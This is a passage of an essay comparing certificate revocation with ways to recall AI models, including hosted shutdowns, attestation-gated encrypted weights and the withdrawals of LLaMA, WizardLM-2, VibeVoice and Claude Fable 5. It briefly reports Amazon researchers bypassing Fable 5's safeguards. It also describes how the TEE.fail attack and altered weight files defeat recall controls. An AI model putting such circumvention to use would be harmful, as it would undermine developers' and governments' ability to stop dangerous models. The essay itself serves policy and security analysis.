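The court order protected only one customer, but DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone because others had trouble too. Some customers that operated critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services, according to a status notice from DigiCert (2024). Some customers had ignored the warning email because they thought it was a scam. The company planned to allow delays only in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers requested them that its staff couldn't review the requests. On August 1 it decided to leave every certificate in place until August 3 unless the customer had confirmed a replacement.

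According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, someone outside GoDaddy noticed that policy information in the company's certificates didn't match the published documents describing them. GoDaddy paused issuance, corrected the documents and started issuing again. Apparently the old certificates would have been acceptable if the documents had originally described them correctly.

GoDaddy said on Mozilla's Bugzilla that it was helping customers, including government, financial and health services, replace their certificates. Less than six hours after the deadline, it had revoked another 57,000. *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (Baran, 2026) reports that a later customer notice gave October 21 as the revocation date. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) gives a corrected total of 403,643, including 25,576 that had already expired.

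Some of the certificates belonged to websites of the government of Gibraltar. The government had to tell visitors that nobody had hacked the sites, but that they still shouldn't click past the browser's warning or enter payment details. GoDaddy reminded customers that a replacement certificate had no effect until they installed it on their server.

### Should the deadlines be strict?

The strongest argument for discretion is that revocation sometimes does much more harm than the fault it corrects. The missing underscore put practically nobody at risk, but revoking the certificates could have hurt people by cutting off critical infrastructure. People who see needless warnings may also learn to ignore real ones.

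In the DigiCert case, Google's Chrome Root Program, which decides which CAs Chrome trusts, said it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the harm of revoking against the harm of waiting. It said one late revocation would not by itself lead to punishment. It agreed that DigiCert's customers faced real difficulties, but repeated its concern that delays were becoming routine.

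There is some evidence for that concern. DigiCert had missed a five-day deadline earlier, according to Rowley in *Digicert*. wangjiatai (2025) reported in *SHECA* that the Chinese authority SHECA postponed a revocation by about eight days in October 2025. CAs can also be slow when the danger is real. In *GoDaddy*, on Mozilla's bug tracker, hanno complained that GoDaddy had not promptly revoked certificates whose private keys had leaked. GoDaddy's address for such reports didn't accept attachments.

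Sectigo's *Understanding deliberate delayed revocation* argues that CAs that get away with delays will start to bend the rules for convenience. Sectigo competes with DigiCert and GoDaddy, so it benefits if their reputations suffer. But CAs have a conflict of interest, because their income comes from the customers who ask for more time, while a misused certificate mostly endangers website visitors, who pay the CA nothing.

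Strict deadlines also give customers a reason to prepare. DigiCert blamed its delay mainly on customers who replaced certificates by hand, and Let's Encrypt credited automation for its 1.7 million replacements. DigiCert planned to add ARI, a feature that lets a CA signal a customer's renewal software to renew a certificate early. Critics pointed out that this wouldn't help customers who had no such software. DigiCert hoped shorter certificate lifetimes would force them to install it.

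Some participants in the DigiCert discussion wanted to go further. One thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone, which would have left customers no time to go to court. Doing so would also have broken websites without warning over a nearly harmless fault. Another suggestion was to refuse future certificates to any customer that used the courts to block a revocation, but DigiCert doubted that it could restrict people's right to sue.

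A member of the Chrome team suggested a better way to handle faults in domain checks. A certificate authority (CA) could confirm control of the domain by several methods when it issues the certificate. If one method later turned out to be flawed, the others would still be good evidence, and the CA wouldn't need to revoke the certificate. DigiCert liked the idea, though it wouldn't help with stolen keys.

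The deadline should probably be firm when someone has stolen a key and more flexible for formal mistakes. To decide which certificates to exempt, Let's Encrypt used public records to pick out the most dangerous ones, which a computer can do for all three million. DigiCert tried to pick out the customers facing the greatest hardship, and had to rely on what they told it. If CAs are to have discretion, basing it on danger is more practical because they can check the danger themselves.

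### Certificate authorities too large to revoke

A stolen CA key is much more dangerous than any of these mistakes, but revoking the CA's own certificate also cuts off every website that depends on it. Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016), in *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, argued that some CAs had become "too big to be revoked", like banks that are too big to fail. They cited a 2013 study in which a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates. Revoking it would have made those websites unavailable, except to people who ignored their browser's warning.

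Their main example was the different treatment of two certificate authorities (CAs) that attackers had broken into. Browser makers and others removed DigiNotar from most lists of trusted CAs, and it went bankrupt. Comodo, which later had about a third of the market, stayed on the lists. Market share may not fully explain the difference, since the two breaches could have differed in severity. But a browser maker that cut off a third of encrypted websites would probably have lost many of its users.

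The paper's solution is to cancel only the certificates that a CA issued after the theft. A date inside the certificate can't settle this, because a thief with the CA's key can write any date there. The proposed system relies on a public log instead:

1. Every certificate has to be in the log before browsers accept it, and the log records when it arrived.
2. The CA keeps a separate revocation key offline, where someone who steals its everyday signing key can't reach it.
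3. After a theft, the CA looks for the first fraudulent certificate in the log.
4. It uses the offline key to revoke its own certificate from that moment.
5. Browsers reject anything logged later and continue to accept older certificates.

Domain owners could also revoke their own certificates without asking the CA.

The cutoff works like the effective revocation date for signed Windows programs, which CAs often set too late. They would probably set it more accurately for website certificates, because a complete public log would let domain owners and researchers search for improperly issued ones.

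Chrome used part of this idea in November 2026, when it stopped trusting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root but kept trusting older ones. This method works less well if the CA issued fraudulent certificates before the cutoff, because browsers then have to find and block them one by one.

Software publishers can sign each product with its own certificate, so that revoking one doesn't disrupt the others. OpenAI used one Mac certificate for four products, so a theft that affected any of them meant new versions of all four. Separate certificates wouldn't have helped, though, if the same process had access to all of them.

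### Revocation under US sanctions

In all the cases so far, somebody had found a security risk or a technical fault. In mid-2026, CAs began revoking certificates because of sanctions instead. After the US Treasury tightened its sanctions in May, CAs revoked the certificates of government bodies and important companies in sanctioned countries, according to *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026).

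GlobalSign revoked many Russian customers' certificates in June. By August, Russian banks had switched to a state-run certificate authority to keep their websites and apps working. In July, all the major providers refused to issue a certificate to a state-run Iranian news agency, and in September Iranian banks moved to Chinese providers. Let's Encrypt said it could still issue certificates to private people and organisations in several of these countries, but not to prohibited parties.

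CAs had reserved revocation rights in their contracts. DigiCert's customer agreement, which a participant quoted in the 2024 discussion, lets the company revoke a certificate to protect its own reputation or if the US government puts the customer on a list of prohibited parties. A DigiCert representative nevertheless argued that CAs shouldn't be able to revoke certificates without a reason, and mentioned past attempts to use revocation to keep customers from leaving.

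The sanctions revocations support the objection that people can use a recall power for ends unrelated to safety, since the banks' websites weren't dangerous to visit. A CA has to obey the law of its own country, so whoever controls that law can decide which foreign organisations it serves. Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificates in 2019 was partly similar, because it also punished Facebook for breaking a contract. But Facebook had misused its certificates, whereas the Russian and Iranian organisations lost theirs because of who they were.

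Most of the organisations had only short outages. Cimpanu reports that the lasting problems were for their customers, because Western browsers and operating systems typically don't trust the new local and state-run CAs. Customers may be tempted to add a state CA to their device's trusted list by hand. Depending on the software, that could let the CA vouch for any website, including a fake one that the government uses to read private messages.

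Using revocation this way can also weaken it as a safety tool. A Russian bank that has moved to the state CA no longer has a GlobalSign certificate to revoke. If criminals later steal the bank's new key, its customers will depend on the state CA to revoke the certificate and on their devices to check whether it has been revoked.

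## What carries over to copies of AI models

Recalls of apps, drivers and boot loaders all depend on software on the owner's device, such as the store app or the firmware, to carry out the order. An AI developer can recall a model only if something similar controls access to the model weights, which depends on who holds them.

| Arrangement | Who can send a stop order | What enforces it | What happens offline |
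| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers | The developer, sometimes because a government orders it to | The servers, which reject requests | The user can't reach the model anyway |
| A partner holds the weights under technical controls | The developer, through the partner or a key server | The partner's servers, or hardware that can't decrypt the weights without a key | The model may keep running until the machine restarts or its key expires |
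| Anyone can download the weights | The developer can only ask websites and hosting companies to delete them | Nothing on the user's machine | The model keeps running |

Many commercial models combine the first two arrangements. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models directly and through cloud companies. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, Amazon copies a developer's model into accounts that the developer can't enter. The developer therefore needs Amazon to act to stop a model there.

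### Why revoking a certificate doesn't stop a model

An operating system can check a program's signature because it has to start the program. A weights file is only data, so the operating system never starts it. Separate inference software reads the file into memory and does the calculations. Free inference programs such as llama.cpp load any weights file in a suitable format without contacting the company that made the file.

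The operating system may check the signature on the inference software, but that software usually comes from a different publisher and can run thousands of other models. Revoking its certificate would disrupt all of them, and the owner could switch to another program.

A platform owner could instead treat a dangerous weights file as malware and send its hash to every device. But changing one of the file's billions of numbers gives it a new hash without noticeably affecting the model. People also alter weights for ordinary reasons, such as storing the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of a speech model that Microsoft withdrew, once included a version compressed this way. Pattern-matching rules like those in Apple's XProtect might recognise some altered copies. However, large models mostly run on Linux servers, where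 no platform owner has a comparable channel to every machine.

### What a signature on a model proves

Model signing applies code signing to model weights. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a signing tool developed with Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Nvidia has since signed the models it publishes in its catalogue.

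The signature protects users against a tampered model published under a trusted name. It doesn't show that the model is safe, and it doesn't prevent anyone from loading it. Software checks the signature only if somebody sets it up to, and the weights work just as well if the user deletes the signature.

Signing models doesn't offer much of a way to revoke them either. By default, the signing tool uses Sigstore, a service that issues certificates lasting about ten minutes and records each signature in a public log. The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the signature stays valid after the certificate expires. By the time a model turns out to be dangerous, there is no current certificate to revoke.

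A company can still require signatures on its own servers and block a withdrawn model by its hash. This would help organisations that want to comply with a recall find the exact files to delete, but people who want to keep the model can ignore the recall.

### Encrypted weights and a key the developer can withhold

Encryption comes much closer to a working recall. The partner stores weights that it can't read, and the developer releases the key only to an approved machine:

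1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the partner.
2. The partner's machine sets up a protected area of memory that its own administrators can't read, and loads the inference software there.
3. The processor computes a hash of that software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This step is known as attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks that the chip is genuine and the software is an approved version.
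5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.

To recall the model, the developer tells the server to refuse further requests. A machine that is already running the model still has the key, so it can continue until it restarts. The developer can shorten this delay by approving only software that erases the key after a set time unless the server renews it.

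Suppose each key lasts 24 hours and machines renew at evenly spread times. After the developer stops renewals, machines keep running for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, even if the partner disconnects them all. But this is a hard-fail policy, so a six-hour breakdown of the key server would stop a quarter of the machines even though nothing is wrong with the model. Renewing keys well before they expire would avoid most of these failures.

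Companies already sell the parts for such a system. Microsoft's Azure cloud can release keys based on attestation, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported protected memory since the H100 generation. Nvidia also runs an OCSP server for the certificates in its chips, so a key server can reject a chip whose certificate Nvidia has revoked. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models to run in customers' own data centres on Nvidia hardware with these protections, including at sites with no outside connection. Google can't send a stop order to a disconnected site, so a recall there would need an expiring key or the customer's help.

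The main purpose of these products is to keep weights and customers' data secret. There doesn't appear to be a public case of a developer recalling a model by withholding a key.

The method assumes that a partner can't extract secrets from a machine in its own building. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that this assumption can be wrong. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server. An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as an approved one. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company or other partner has.

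Once somebody has extracted an unencrypted copy of the weights, withholding the decryption key has no effect on that copy or any copies made from it. A stolen signing key is easier to deal with, because revoking its certificate can still stop the thief's programs on devices that check for revocation.

### Three withdrawals of weights that people had already copied

Meta and Microsoft have tried to withdraw model weights after other people already had copies. In all three cases below, the withdrawal affected some download sites but left working copies elsewhere.

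| Model | When it became available | Withdrawal | Copies that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's LLaMA | To approved researchers from February 24, 2023, and leaked a week later | Takedown notice to GitHub dated March 20 | A file-sharing download that no single site controls |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2 | April 15, 2024 | Within hours | Re-uploads and copies at hosting companies |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice, largest version | August 26, 2025 | By September 4 | Re-uploads and a community version |

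Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. No technical measure stopped them from sharing it. A week later, a user on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central copy to delete. People soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests.

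Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) was a copyright complaint about a GitHub project called llama-dl. It alleged that most of the project's forks, the copies other users had made, infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub published the notice the next day and applied it to the project's whole network of 403 repositories.

GitHub acted quickly, but the 403 repositories were copies of a tool for downloading LLaMA's weights from elsewhere, not LLaMA itself. GitHub doesn't normally accept files as large as the weights. Removing the tool made LLaMA harder to find but didn't affect anyone who had already downloaded it. In June, two US senators complained that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

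Microsoft researchers deleted their language model WizardLM-2 a few hours after publishing it. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before its deletion and then reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

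Hosting companies had copies too. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company had just started running the largest version when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available and published its own toxicity results. DeepInfra's page offering the smallest version, *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024), was still online when the company was advertising Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model released more than a year later.

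VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of speech from text at a time, with as many as four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) gives August 25 as the release date, and the company published the largest version's weights a day later. Microsoft took down the project after finding that people were using VibeVoice in ways it hadn't intended. On September 5 it wrote that the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible." It later changed the notice to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

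By then Microsoft couldn't prevent unintended use of the copies it had already distributed. According to the community's *VibeVoice* project history, volunteers made a backup on September 4. Two days later they promised code for further training the model, and a later version of *VibeVoice* included an invitation to adapt it to a new voice. Development continued into December. On Hugging Face, a user who uploaded a copy of the largest *VibeVoice* model thanked another user for the re-upload it came from.

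Microsoft's own withdrawal was only partial. It left a smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, on Hugging Face, and in December it published a new speech model in the same family.

Microsoft also lacked the copyright claim that Meta had used against copies of LLaMA. Meta had never licensed the public to share its model, whereas Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. AEmotion Studio cites that licence for its own copy. A developer that publishes weights under such a licence will struggle to get them removed on copyright grounds, even from a website that obeys every valid request.

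Nobody has counted the copies of any of these models, so nobody knows how complete they are. The time between release and withdrawal made little difference to whether copies survived. Copies of WizardLM-2 survived even though it was withdrawn after a few hours, because one person with a complete copy can supply everyone else.

### How Anthropic's hosted models went offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one.

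The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Washington on June 11. The order reached Anthropic the next day.

| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, by an Anthropic source's account |
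| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 p.m. | Simon Willison, a programmer in California, can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that it is revoking access at Anthropic's request |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's access through Anthropic's programming interface ends |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |

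Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the phone call, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the written order. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the status notice. Amazon's notice, with a timestamp that is apparently in UTC, is in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and Notion's is in Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

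The most precise time for the loss of access comes from Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until a request failed. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order, and 69 minutes after the status page announced the suspension. He measured only one account, so other users may have lost access earlier or later. The time since the order also includes however long Anthropic spent deciding how to comply, so it doesn't show how fast the company could turn off a model in an emergency.

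Access seems to have ended on every commercial channel. Amazon's notice covered all users in all regions, and Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same. The State of AI reports that access also ended on Microsoft's cloud and in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. Anthropic later wrote that it would re-enable Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which confirms that the model had been unavailable on all three. Products built on the model also lost access. Netlify, a web-hosting company, reported failing requests early the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

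In the spring, Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an older model related to the two that were withdrawn. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some still had it, and Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they did. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join, was told it would no longer get access. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 but may have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The two named models were almost completely withdrawn, but some users kept a model with similar abilities.

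The shutdown also reached far more people than the order required, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so cut off everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Anthropic's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. Developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

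Some of those rivals can't be recalled. The Chinese company MiniMax advertised that nobody could centrally switch off its M3 model, whose weights are downloadable. Companies that expect sudden shutdowns may choose a model that no developer or government can withdraw, even if they have no harmful use in mind. The Russian banks that moved to a state-run certificate authority that summer did so for a similar reason.

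Hosted models are also easy to bring back. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and agencies, which numbered over 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of the big cloud companies got it back soon afterwards, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

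During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The classifier runs on the servers, so every user got it at once. Anyone running downloaded weights could leave out such a classifier.

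### Can anyone recall released weights?

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident-response plans from cybersecurity and other industries to dangerous AI. Its measures range from restricting particular users or features to shutting down a model. It recommends that developers prepare these measures in advance and secure the right to use them in their customer agreements. The events of June 2026 support this advice, since Anthropic could stop its models only because it and its partners controlled the servers.

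The paper's proposals cover only models whose developers control access. It explicitly excludes openly released models, on the grounds that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for them. Even researchers who see large benefits in open release accept that it is hard to reverse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list the inability to withdraw access as a feature that distinguishes open models from closed ones.

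They disagree with advocates of tighter control mainly about how much this matters. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the risk of releasing a model depends on what it adds to the tools people already have. If a harmful task is just as easy with a search engine or an older model, withdrawing the new one would achieve little. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of models with openly released weights.

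This is a good reason not to recall a model over a minor flaw, but a weaker one if the model turns out, months after release, to have a dangerous ability no earlier model had. By then people may have trained the weights further or built better tools around them, so pre-release tests can underestimate what the model can do.

404 Media's conclusion that WizardLM-2 can effectively never be removed from the internet is right about complete removal. A partial recall might still reduce use, especially of very large models. The largest WizardLM-2 has about 141 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 282 GB:

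141 billion × 2 bytes = 282 GB

Running a large AI model without compression can take at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, so most people would use it through a hosting company. If a few large hosts agreed to drop the model, many of its users would lose access within hours. A 7-billion-parameter model needs only about 14 GB, so people can run it on a good gaming computer without a host. Removing a model from hosting services also wouldn't stop a well-funded group that had saved the weights, and that group could do more harm than the ordinary users who lost access.

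A developer that is unsure about a model can offer it from its own servers first and publish the weights later. This delays researchers who need a copy they can study and change, and users who can't send their data to an outside server. But the WizardLM team had only one overlooked test to finish. If the team had hosted the model first, it could have taken the model offline, run the test and then released the weights, without leaving untested copies in other people's hands.
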